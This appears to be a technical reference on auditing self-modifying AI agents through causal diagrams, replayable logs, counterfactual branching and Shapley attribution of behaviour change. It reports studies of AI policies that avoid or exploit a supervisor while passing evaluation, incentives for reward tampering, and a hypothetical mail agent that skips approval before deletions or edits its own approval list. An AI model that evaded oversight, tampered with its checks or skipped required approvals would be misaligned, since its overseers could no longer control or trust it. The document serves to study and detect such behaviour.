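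All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result in the supervision experiment. The off-switch results come from 15 runs each, and virtual Sarsa switched between strategies in some of them. Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning, if it tries every action in every state often enough, learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. The supervisor's rule has an arrow into the executed action in the diagram for evolution strategies but not in the diagram for Q-learning, where avoiding the supervisor therefore gains nothing.

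The two algorithms that ignore interventions leave the off switch alone, but they also drink a bottle of whisky that makes their later moves erratic, because they don't count those moves as a consequence of drinking. Langlois and Everitt still find them arguably preferable in the supervision experiment, since their attempts to exploit the flaw are visible, whereas the policy from evolution strategies would pass any evaluation in the simulation.

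These environments have only a handful of states, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, so the results don't predict what a large language model will learn from overrides. But they show that an auditor can't infer an incentive from the environment alone. The diagram has to represent what the learning process optimises, which may differ from how the world works.

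### The policy as a node

In the diagrams so far, someone has decided in advance which node is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues try to identify these nodes by experiment. They give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is its policy. Arrows can run between mechanisms, so the diagram can show a policy responding to changes in how the world works.

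Their example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.7. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts stepping left. Because the mouse's policy changes in response, the diagram includes an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy.

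The mouse's policy also responds to the ice. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, so position is only a means. The mouse still responds to the cheese when everything downstream of the cheese is cut off, so the cheese is an end in itself. Kenton and colleagues can use such experiments to label decisions and utilities from behaviour, provided that the system responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can change every mechanism.

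"Discovering Agents" defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy that no longer learns usually fails this test, while the training process that produced it passes. The timing of the intervention matters because the system can adapt to a change made before it settles on a policy, but not to one made afterwards.

Self-modification blurs that distinction. If the auditor changes the mailbox for one session and then restores the agent's saved state, the agent can respond only with its existing policy. If the agent keeps its memory through a month of changed sessions, its policy can adapt. Suppose the owner normally takes hours to approve a deletion and the agent has stopped asking, so the auditor arranges for approvals to arrive at once. If the agent gradually starts asking again, its policy was responding to the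 delay. The auditor can then make the agent's ratings independent of speed. If the agent stops responding to the delay, speed mattered only as a way to get better ratings.

The same method exposes mistakes in diagrams. Kenton and colleagues returned to the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. If its developers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts also changes the predictions, and therefore the policy. The system then adapts to the way it influences people, although the original diagram shows no incentive to influence them. *Agent Incentives* states that the predictions must concern the original user, but its diagram looks the same whether or not they do. In another case, one part of the system chooses actions and another predicts their reward. A diagram with the predictor as the only decision-maker wrongly implies that the system has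 no incentive to influence the world.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no mechanism except a policy responds to other mechanisms. A self-modifying system can easily break this condition, because its edits may change how its tools report results or how its harness scores them. An edit can also add an arrow to the diagram, for instance by giving the agent a tool that can write to its list of actions requiring approval. The auditor has to check the diagram again after such an edit.

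### From an incentive to behaviour

Even a correct diagram doesn't show that a trained system acts on an incentive. A path means that one variable can affect another, but the actual effect may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore write in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can rule out instrumental goals but can't establish that they exist. The definitions also describe optimal policies, and a real system may never have discovered that tampering would increase its reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents that run for long periods, an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

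The absence of a path also gives limited reassurance. It shows that an agent maximising the stated objective has no reason to tamper, but training may have produced a system that pursues something else, and the diagram of the stated objective doesn't cover that case.

An experiment can test whether a system acts on an incentive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes two conditions in which the agent has permission to take a certain action, but the action helps with its task in only one of them. For the mail agent, the auditor could allow edits to the list of actions that require approval. In half of the runs, removing "delete" from the list would let the agent finish sooner, and in the other half the mailbox program would require approval regardless. If the agent removes the entry equally often in both halves, the time saved is probably not the reason.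 If it does so mainly when the edit saves time, the incentive in the diagram affects what the agent does.

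## Keeping records that allow replay and branching

An auditor can delete a note from the current agent at any time, but needs earlier states of the agent and its mailbox to estimate the note's total effect or explain Tuesday's deletion. A self-modifying system overwrites these states as it works, so its operator has to save them before anyone knows which questions an auditor will ask.

A replay reconstructs a past run from its saved record. A branch shares a recorded past with another run, then continues under a changed condition, for example, without the note.

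### What to record

| Record | For the mail agent | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Version of every component | Copies of the instructions, memory, skills and harness, and the exact model version | Restoring the agent of a given day |
| Model and tool responses, with the requests | Each full prompt and reply, and each result from the mailbox | Replaying a session without calling the model |
| Random seeds or generator states, where available | The state of the random number generator at each word | Rerunning a decision with the same draws |
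| What the agent retrieved from memory | The text of the notes it opened | Separating notes that the model read from notes that stayed on disk |
| Each edit and its trigger | The old text, the new text and the message that came before | Finding out what led the agent to write the note |
| Parent of each version | The version from which each edit started | Tracing the lineage, including abandoned versions |

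The operator should keep a record of retrieval even if it has a copy of the memory folder, because the copy doesn't show which notes reached the model. It should also keep the records where the agent cannot write to them, since a self-improving system may alter or omit them.

Researchers can check automatically whether two runs are comparable. In *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how to maintain an agent's memory on a limited budget, every run starts by saving a fingerprint of its code, its seed and the schedule of changes in its environment. The study compares only runs with matching fingerprints. The model's sampling still varies, so a rerun reproduces the conditions but not the individual results.

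### ActiveGraph

Most agent programs keep the agent's state in several places and write a separate log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that runs agents and computes their state from the log instead.

The log is append-only, so the program adds events but never changes or removes them. Events include a user's goal, a model's reply, a tool's result and a change to the agent's own rules. Each one records an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it and a timestamp. It may also have a "caused by" pointer to the event that triggered it.

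ActiveGraph reconstructs the state at any moment by starting from an empty state and applying the events in order. The result is a graph of objects, such as documents and claims, joined by relations. Pieces of code called behaviours react to changes in the graph by calling models or tools, then record the results as new events. An auditor can recover the state before a certain edit by applying only the events that precede it.

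ActiveGraph caches every response under a hash of the request, which is a short code computed from the instructions, messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. During a replay, the program uses the saved response for any request with the same hash instead of making a new call.

Replay has two modes. In permissive mode, the program makes a fresh call whenever a request has changed, for instance because someone edited a prompt. In strict mode, the program reruns the behaviours, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. Code that reads the computer's clock directly can pass a permissive replay but will fail a strict one. A successful strict replay shows that the code around the model reproduces the run when it gets the same responses, but not that the model would give those responses again.

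To create a branch, ActiveGraph copies the parent run's events up to a chosen point and continues with a separate log. If the branch starts at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward have to be run. Afterwards, ActiveGraph lists the objects, relations and updates that differ between the two runs. Nakajima suggests testing a proposed self-modification by applying it in a branch and comparing the outcome with the parent's.

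The program comes with a demonstration that researches three companies for an investor. It produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and ends with 93 objects and 76 relations. A reader can trace a claim in a finished memo to its source document and to the model request that produced it. The demonstration takes all its responses from supplied files, so no model runs, and two runs give identical logs. It demonstrates record-keeping, and Nakajima's paper does not evaluate a self-improving agent or claim that ActiveGraph makes agents perform better.

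*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an improvement loop later run on ActiveGraph, in which a language model proposed repairs to an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The two earliest runs saved only the average change in accuracy on held-out questions, so nobody can now tell which answers changed. Replaying the logs doesn't help because the program never wrote the individual results to them. Later runs record those results, but Nakajima published them without the cached responses, so outsiders can recompute the statistics but can't replay the runs without the cache.

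### Why one branch is not enough

Suppose the auditor branches the mail agent's log just before the agent wrote its note, and blocks the note. The cache reproduces the original run exactly up to that point, and then the model samples new replies. If the agent asks for approval in the branch but skipped it in the original run, the missing note may be the reason, or the model may have sampled a different reply by chance. Replaying the original can't show which explanation is right, because the cache returns the same reply each time. Nakajima writes that estimating the noise in the *Regimes* experiments requires fresh calls.

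Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how much branches differ by chance. She stopped coding agents 30 or 70 percent of the way through a task, rebuilt their working environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. Branches continued by the same model served as controls. At temperature 0, one model's controls departed from the original run in 90 to 96 percent of cases, and the other's in 50 to 53 percent. The models differed in both size and how their weights were compressed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

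When the larger model handed over to the smaller one early in the task, the next action differed from the original in 77 percent of branches, compared with 6 percent of controls, so the swap must account for most of the divergence. After early swaps in either direction, only 3 to 8 percent of the original run's remaining actions came before the first divergence, which made the rest of the recording of little use for predicting what the new model would do. An auditor therefore has to run the branch rather than assemble it from old logs.

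Now suppose the auditor starts 20 branches with an edit and 20 without it. The agent deletes a message without asking in 14 of the first group and 9 of the second, or 70 and 45 percent. The difference is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent interval of

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.30

The interval runs from −5 to 55 points, so the edit may have a large effect or none. The auditor would have learned almost nothing from a single pair of branches. If the edit did nothing and the agent skipped at the combined rate of 57.5 percent in both conditions, the two branches would still disagree 49 percent of the time. With 100 branches per condition and the same rates, the interval would run from about 12 to 38 points.

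*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses replay to study agents playing a social-deduction game. It saves a checkpoint at the start of each game day, then replays the day with one player's speech reworded. For each of these replays, it also runs two with no rewording, to measure how much the game varies anyway. All replays share the cached responses up to the first reworded speech, so random variation can begin only at that point.

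An audit can also blame the wrong step if it branches too early. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that caused an agent's failure by redrawing one step at a time and running the agent forward repeatedly. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws every later one, including the decision that mattered, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain. This rule found the right step in an artificial three-step system where the cause was known. However, its result can depend on the number of branches, because a larger sample may reveal a small effect at a later step.

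### Giving both branches the same luck

An auditor can reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in both conditions. Let Y₁ be the outcome with the edit and Y₀ the outcome without it. The variance of their difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

Independent branches have a covariance of zero. If the same random numbers tend to push both branches towards the same outcome, the covariance is positive and the difference between them becomes less noisy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds this benefit in an economic simulation when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated. However, *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample to the general claim that sharing random draws reduces variance when training agents.

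Suppose the 40 branches in the example formed 20 pairs, with the two branches in each pair sharing random numbers. The agent skips in both branches of 8 pairs, only in the branch with the edit in 6, only in the branch without it in 1, and in neither branch in 5. The totals are still 14 and 9, but the approximate interval narrows to between 1.5 and 48.5 points. The interval is rough because only seven pairs disagree, and seven fair coin flips would split 6 to 1 or more unevenly one time in eight.

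Starting both branches from the same seed often doesn't give matching events the same random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why with a simulated epidemic. Suppose a vaccine has no effect, but the program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person. Every later event then receives a different number than it would have without the vaccine, so the two epidemics diverge. The paper's method instead computes each random number from the seed and a fixed identifier for the event. For the mail agent, the identifier could combine the message, the type of decision and the position of the word in the reply.

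Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, shared random numbers between different language models answering the same benchmark questions. This let them reach the same conclusions with up to 75 percent fewer samples than independent draws needed. The method requires that the models use the same vocabulary of tokens and that their scores be positively correlated. Two versions of an agent that differ only in a note meet the first requirement automatically.

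### Gumbel-max counterfactuals

Shared random numbers can also help with a single case, such as Tuesday's deletion. The auditor then needs to specify how the model turns probabilities and random numbers into words. The Gumbel-max construction does this by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choosing the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token t with the largest log p(t) + g(t)

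Each g(t) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, so the model samples each token with exactly its original probability. To generate a counterfactual, the auditor changes the prompt, gets the new probabilities, and reuses the same values of g.

Suppose one token decides whether the agent asks or deletes. With the note, the probabilities are 0.6 for asking and 0.4 for deleting. Without it, they are 0.8 and 0.2. If g is 0.2 for asking and 0.9 for deleting, the totals with the note are −0.31 and −0.02, so the agent deletes. Without the note, they are −0.02 and −0.71, so the agent asks, which means the note made the difference. If g for deleting had been 2.0, the agent would have deleted with or without the note.

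The construction has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the original token changes only if some other token has become more likely relative to it. In the example, removing the note can turn a deletion into a request for approval but never the reverse. The note therefore made the difference in exactly half of the deletions, which is the lowest share these rates allow.

A different sampler could give a different answer with the same rates. Suppose the agent draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and deletes when u is below 0.4 with the note but when u is above 0.8 without it. The rates are still 40 and 20 percent, but every deletion with the note would have been a request for approval without it. This sampler is contrived, but an auditor could not rule it out with any number of branches that use independent draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel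 Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can agree on the results of every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel version partly by its established use in models of human choice. An auditor who knows which sampler the agent used has a better justification, although the answer still applies only to that sampler.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the random number generator's state at each token, which takes far less space than storing a noise value for every word in the vocabulary. They had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The new version matched the original for longer than it did with fresh noise, but it eventually diverged and ended more happily. The method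 reuses noise by position, so if one version becomes a word longer, the later noise falls on different words. Chatzi and colleagues also note that common shortcuts that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee of counterfactual stability.

If nobody stored the noise, a method from Ravfogel and colleagues can sample values consistent with the observed text, provided the model's scores for every possible token are available. This gives a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one. They tested the method on a model whose weights they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When they regenerated 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent of the new versions mentioned Rome, and unrelated details also changed.

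Long agent sessions are harder because, once two branches have called different tools and read different results, it is unclear which of their later decisions should use the same random numbers. Shah leaves this problem open. Customers of hosted models often can't control the random numbers and have to rely on running branches repeatedly.

### What a "caused by" pointer records

Nakajima writes that one can reconstruct the full causal structure of the demonstration from its log. This is correct if "causal structure" means which event triggered which behaviour. Such a reconstruction doesn't establish that the result depended on the content of the trigger.

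Suppose the mail agent wrote "prefers quick action" right after the owner typed "just clear this out", and the log has a pointer from the note to that message. The agent might have written the same note after any message that day, because its instructions tell it to record preferences. In that case, the pointer would be accurate, but the owner's wording would have made no difference. Nor does a missing pointer show that something had no influence. The model reads its standing instructions with every request, so they can affect every note even if each pointer leads to a message from the owner.

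The pointer tells the auditor where to start. The auditor can branch just before the message, replace it with a neutral one such as "please sort these", and count how often the agent still writes the note. In a second set of branches, the auditor can keep the message and change the instructions. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a branch from a saved state doesn't by itself identify a cause. Experimenters still have to state what they randomised or controlled, how many repeats they ran, and which confounders remain.

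### Actions outside the record

When ActiveGraph replays a deletion, it returns the saved confirmation and leaves the mailbox unchanged, so replay doesn't undo the original deletion. After the branch point, the agent may call tools that take real actions. An auditor who connects the branch to the owner's mailbox could lose another contract, so each branch needs its own copy of the mailbox and a substitute for any tool that sends messages or spends money.

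Coding tasks suit this approach because a sealed container can hold everything the agent touches. Gonuguntla rebuilt each environment by rerunning the recorded commands, and in 707 of 708 branches all the return codes, which show whether a command succeeded, matched the originals. Matching codes don't prove that every file was identical, but they make large errors unlikely. Email is harder to handle this way because it depends on other people. The auditor can restore the reply to a message the agent sent but can't find out how the recipient would have answered a different one. For now, Shah excludes real tools with side effects from the method and uses simulated ones.

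Running more branches doesn't correct errors in the reconstruction of the original session. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) deliberately disturbed some replayed tool results while training coding agents. Averaging two counterfactual runs recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the lost performance, but according to the paper, averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. If the auditor's simulated owner approves every request at once while the real owner takes hours, a thousand branches will only give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves when approval is immediate. The auditor can look for such a shift by running branches with nothing changed. If the agent skipped approval in 40 of 100 recorded sessions but only 20 of 100 unchanged branches from the same starting points, something in the reconstruction or the model service differs from the original, and the auditor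 has to find it before testing any edit.

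## Dividing a change in behaviour among the parts that changed

By the end of its second week, the mail agent may differ from its first-week version by more than one note. It may also have saved a new skill or edited its instructions, and its owner may be getting different mail. An auditor who has saved copies can measure how much each change matters by building agents that combine old and new components and running them all on the same tasks. This method is called component swapping.

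### New mail or a new agent

The auditor first separates the effect of the new mail from that of the new agent. Suppose the agent skipped asking for approval in 10 percent of deletions in the first week and 41 percent in the second. In the first week, newsletters made up half of the messages and personal letters the other half. In the second, nine messages in ten were newsletters. The auditor runs both versions of the agent on both mixes of mail and gets these skip rates:

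| | First-week mail | Second-week mail |
|---|---|---|
| First-week agent | 10% | 14% |
| Second-week agent | 25% | 41% |

The first-week agent skips for 15 percent of newsletters and 5 percent of letters. The second-week agent skips for 45 percent of newsletters and still 5 percent of letters.

If the mail changes first, it accounts for 4 points of the 31-point rise and the agent for 27. If the agent changes first, it accounts for 15 points and the mail for 16. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 12 of the points appear only when the agent has become worse at handling newsletters and newsletters have also become more common. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on whether the other has occurred.

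An auditor interested only in the agent can avoid dividing those 12 points by using one fixed mix of mail. On the owner's current mail, the agent's changes add 27 points.

### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, give a general method for such problems. It starts from a causal diagram of variables X₁ to Xₙ and writes each variable's mechanism as a probability distribution given its direct causes, or "parents". Multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability of any combination of values:

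P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The method assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. An analyst can then calculate what would have happened if only some mechanisms had changed, by using the new versions of those mechanisms in the product and the old versions of the rest. In the mail example, the mechanisms are the mix of messages and the skip rate for each type. Combining the new mix with the old skip rates gives the 14 percent in the table.

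Budhathoki and colleagues replace the mechanisms in succession and record how far the outcome moves each time. Because these amounts depend on the order, they average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For k changed parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

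The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The term v(S) is the outcome when the parts in S are new and all the others are old. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. In the mail example, the new mail gets (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 points and the new agent gets (27 + 15) / 2 = 21.

Shapley values always add up to the total change. A part that makes no difference in any combination gets zero, and two parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values. A value can be negative if a part mostly pushed the outcome the other way. These are properties of a fair division, but they don't make it the only correct description of what happened. For example, the Shapley values split the 12 interaction points equally between the mail and the agent, but no experiment could show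 that an equal split is right.

Janzing later co-wrote a criticism of this averaging, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a shop whose revenue is units sold times average price, where the price also affects how many units people buy. If the price has to change before sales respond, half of the orderings in the Shapley average are causally impossible. The paper therefore credits sales only with what they add to the change in revenue after the price has taken its new value. In its simulations, this ordered method came closer than the Shapley value to the true contributions when both factors changed. However, the comparison favours the ordered method because the true contributions are defined by the causal order.

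An auditor can combine the new memory with the old instructions, or the old memory with the new instructions, so an agent's components can be swapped in any order. Someone reconstructing how the agent changed from day to day should follow the order in which the edits happened. Shapley values, which average over all orders, suit someone who wants a single summary that favours no order.

### When only the logs remain

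Sometimes the auditor can't run the first-week agent, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn its model. The auditor then has to estimate the 14 percent in the table from the logs, using either regression or re-weighting. With regression, the auditor estimates the skip rate for each type of message from the first week and applies it to the second week's mix, which gives 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14. With re-weighting, the auditor counts each first-week newsletter 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.5) and each first-week letter 0.2 times (0.1 / 0.5), which also gives 14.

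With many variables, either calculation can go wrong. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine them so that one can correct the other. With one explanatory variable X and an outcome Y, their estimate is

average of g(X) in the new data + average of a(X) × (Y − g(X)) in the old data

Here g(X) is the regression's prediction and a(X) is the weight. Suppose the regression ignores the type of message and predicts 10 percent for everything. The first term is then 10 and the second is 0.5 × 1.8 × (15 − 10) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (5 − 10) = 4, so the total is still 14. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average to zero for each type, so the second term is zero. With more variables, only the regression or the weights need to be correct at each step.

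The estimator needs an order in which causes come before their effects, but not a complete causal diagram. It also needs overlap. If invoices arrived only in the second week, the old logs can't show how the old agent would have handled them. Finally, it assumes that no unrecorded factor changed between the periods and affected both the explanatory variables and the outcome. An owner who was in more of a hurry in the second week could break that assumption by choosing different messages to clear and wording the requests differently.

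Two studies of pay in the United States show that analyses using the same causal diagram can reach different answers. Using census records from 1994, Budhathoki and colleagues attributed nearly all of the difference between the shares of men and women earning over $50,000 to men and women with the same level of education having different occupations. Using survey data from 2015, Quintas-Martinez and colleagues attributed most of the gap in hourly wages to differences in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. Both could be right, because the studies used different years, measures of pay and estimators.

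A mechanism that never changed can also seem to contribute, because two samples from the same source will differ slightly by chance. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test whether each variable still depends on the period once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they set its mechanism's contribution to zero. This step is easier with an agent's files, because a file that is identical in both versions can't have contributed.

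An auditor may also be able to use the logs to find which aspect of the mail made an unchanged agent perform worse. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) keep a model fixed and divide the change in its performance among changes in the data. They assume that the causal diagram is known and has no unobserved variables, and that its mechanisms shift independently. The new data must also stay within the range of the old, because the method re-weights old cases to imitate each combination of shifts.

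The causal diagram matters because the same change in performance can have different explanations. Suppose a model predicts Y by multiplying X by φ, and the averages of both variables move from μ₁ to μ₂. The model's mean squared error then changes by (1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²). Zhang and colleagues show that this change is the same whether X causes Y and the source of X shifted, or Y causes X and the source of Y shifted. An auditor should attribute the change to X in the first case and to Y in the second, but can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

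In one case study, researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care on data from Midwestern hospitals and tested it on data from Southern ones. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the training data. The attribution method assigned 29.5 percent of the rise in error to the difference in patients' ages. Retraining with more older patients then removed 36.6 percent of the rise. The two figures needn't match, since retraining changes the model, which the attribution held fixed.

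### Swapping an agent's components

An auditor with working copies can do without most of these assumptions, because the auditor chooses which version of each component to install. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the tasks, the scoring rule and the simulated owner's replies.
2. Compare the old and new copies of every component, and set aside the identical ones.
3. Build an agent for each combination of old and new versions of the remaining components.
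4. Run each agent many times in shuffled order, and restore its saved state after every run so that it can't change during the test.
5. Check that the all-old and all-new agents behave as the original versions did, then compare the combinations.

With k changed components, there are 2ᵏ combinations, each a separate agent to test. At 100 runs per agent, two components need 400 runs, five need 3,200 and ten need 102,400. The auditor can reduce the number by treating related files as one component or by sampling some of the orders. Grouping is sometimes unavoidable. If a new skill calls a tool that exists only in the new harness, an agent with the new skill and the old harness will fail for a reason that never arose in the agent's history.

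In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components: tools, a planning instruction, working memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection (a prompt to review each step). Liu switched each component on or off rather than between old and new versions, but the arithmetic is the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and was scored from 0 to 1. The Shapley values were +0.177 for tools, −0.029 for planning and +0.004 for reflection.

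Reflection's value was close to zero, although it changed the score in particular combinations. Adding it to tools alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, while adding it to tools and step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Liu then repeated the main combinations with ten random seeds. The harm remained (0.233 to 0.193), but the benefit almost vanished (0.215 to 0.220), which shows that an apparent interaction can be noise.

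The values also depend on the tasks and the model. Reflection's value was +0.065 on school mathematics problems. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools hurt the smaller Llama model by 0.072 and helped the 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount, although the larger model's result comes from a single seed.

Liu found that a formula giving each component a fixed effect, whatever else was switched on, explained 92 percent of the variation among the 32 combinations. Most of the variation is the difference between agents with tools, which averaged 0.204, and agents without them, which averaged 0.043, so the formula could fit well and still miss interactions among the other four components. Liu's conclusion that developers can assess components independently therefore goes too far.

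A Shapley division is hard to check against independent evidence. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) compares the Shapley values of an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules with ratings from a language model, and reports correlations of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67. The ratings measure how good each module's output looked, so the agreement suggests that better modules contributed more, but it doesn't show that the method divided a particular change correctly.

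### An edited description and a growing memory

Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description happens to include all four combinations of two components, the self-description and the memory. GPT-4.1 mini ran under either an old self-description, which told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, or an edited one, which told it to be concise and decisive. It had either no memory or memory from a training phase, in which the agent worked under the edited description and chose which interactions to store. Users in that phase repeatedly asked for quick, confident answers, and one said that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness".

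Each version of the agent then advised on five risky decisions: rolling out a security patch, handling a suspicious payment, telling a customer about a possible data breach, approving a contract and installing a hurried software fix. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. These are the averages:

| Description | Memory | Edited style | Action bias | Thoroughness | Uncertainty awareness | Fit with current description |
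|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Old | Accumulated | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

"Edited style" measures how concise and decisive the answers were, the two qualities specified in the edited description. It rose by 5.0 points when both components changed. Tallam doesn't divide this rise between them, so the division below is this reference's own calculation from the published averages.

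Switching the description first takes the score from 2.0 to 7.0. The description gets all 5.0 points, and adding the memory afterwards contributes nothing. Switching the memory first takes the score from 2.0 to 5.4, so the memory gets 3.4 points and the description only the remaining 1.6. The Shapley values are

description: (5.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 3.3

memory: (3.4 + 0) / 2 = 1.7

The memory's contribution is zero in the first order partly because of the scale. The judge gave whole numbers up to 7, so an average of 7.0 means every answer already had the highest possible score. Thoroughness had room to fall further, and there the same calculation attributes 1.8 points of the 3.2-point fall to the memory and 1.4 to the description. Which component mattered more therefore depends on which scale the auditor uses.

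### What a rollback undoes

Rolling back a component means putting its old version back. As a causal test, it shows how much of the present behaviour depends on the new version while everything else stays as it is now. Tallam's agent still scored 5.4 for the edited style after its old description had returned, compared with 2.0 at the start. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

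Tallam calls this the hysteresis ratio. It is 0 if a rollback restores the old behaviour completely and 1 if the rollback has no effect. Applying the same formula to the table gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and uncertainty awareness, so restoring the description brought back even less of the agent's caution than the published ratio suggests.

The Shapley values do not show this. Rolling back the description lowered the score from 7.0 to 5.4, not to the 3.7 that someone might expect from its share of 3.3 of the 5.0 points. Removing the memory while keeping the edited description would not have lowered the score at all.

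| Question | Description | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the new version add to the old agent? | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| How much does restoring the old version remove from the new agent? | 1.6 | 0 |
| What is its average contribution over both orders? | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Either component can produce most of the edited style without the other, so removing one leaves most of it in place. The effects of rolling back each one separately add up to 1.6 points, but rolling back both would remove all 5.0. Conversely, if a new instruction tells an agent to use a new skill, and neither has any effect alone, rolling back either one will undo the whole change, although each has a Shapley value of only half of it. To predict a rollback's effect, an auditor should test that exact combination of old and new components instead of adding up Shapley values.

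Deleting the mail agent's note brought the skip rate from 40 to 20 in 100, while the first-week agent skipped in 10. The deletion therefore left 10 points of the original 30-point difference, a ratio of 0.33. With 100 runs of each version, the remaining 10-point difference has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 20 points, so the true ratio could be close to zero or about twice as large. The ratio is even less reliable when the original change was small, because the auditor is then dividing by a number that may be mostly noise.

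These tests measure an agent that stops changing once the auditor has restored the component. If the agent goes back to work, it can use its memory to rewrite its old description. This is one form of the carryover that complicates live experiments.

### What was in the memory?

Tallam interprets the 0.68 as a ratchet, in which an edit to the description shapes the memory, so its effect remains after the edit is removed. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the agent with memory had worked under the edited description and had also been asked for speed by its users, while the control had experienced neither. An agent with the old description might have stored the same requests and scored just as high, in which case the edit left nothing in the memory. Calling the result drift would also be questionable, since an agent that remembers its team's wish for short answers may be doing what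 the team wants.

To separate the two explanations, the auditor needs memories from more than one kind of training. The auditor could train four copies of the agent, two under each description. In each pair, one copy would serve users who ask for speed, and the other would serve users who express no preference. All four would then take the test under the old description. If the copy trained under the old description with users who ask for speed also scores about 5.4, the users' requests are enough to explain the result. If the copy trained under the edited description with users who express no preference scores well above 2.0, the edit has affected the memory. The auditor would still need another test to find out whether the memory's content matters or only the presence of extra text.

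The scores are also uncertain. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary and notes that it used one family of models and a small set of tasks. The paper reports no repeated runs, and every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with one answer to each of the five tasks. Even if all five scores were higher after the rollback than in the control, that would happen by chance one time in 32 if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower.

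The judge also saw the agent's current self-description with each answer, which it needed to rate how well the two matched. But it may have rated the same answer as more decisive when the description called for caution. An auditor repeating the experiment could have one judge rate the style without the description and a second judge rate the match.

Tallam's narrower claim, that restoring a self-description can fail to restore behaviour, doesn't depend on where the memory came from. The difference between 2.0 and 5.4 supports the claim for these five tasks, but estimating the size of the remaining effect would require repeated runs.

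## Testing whether memory and stated reasons guide decisions

Tallam's experiment left open whether the content of the agent's memory mattered or only the presence of extra text. The same doubt arises whenever an agent appears to have learned something. Suppose the mail agent has stored the lesson "ask before deleting invoices", then asks about an invoice and says it is following the lesson. It might have asked anyway because the sender had marked the message as urgent.

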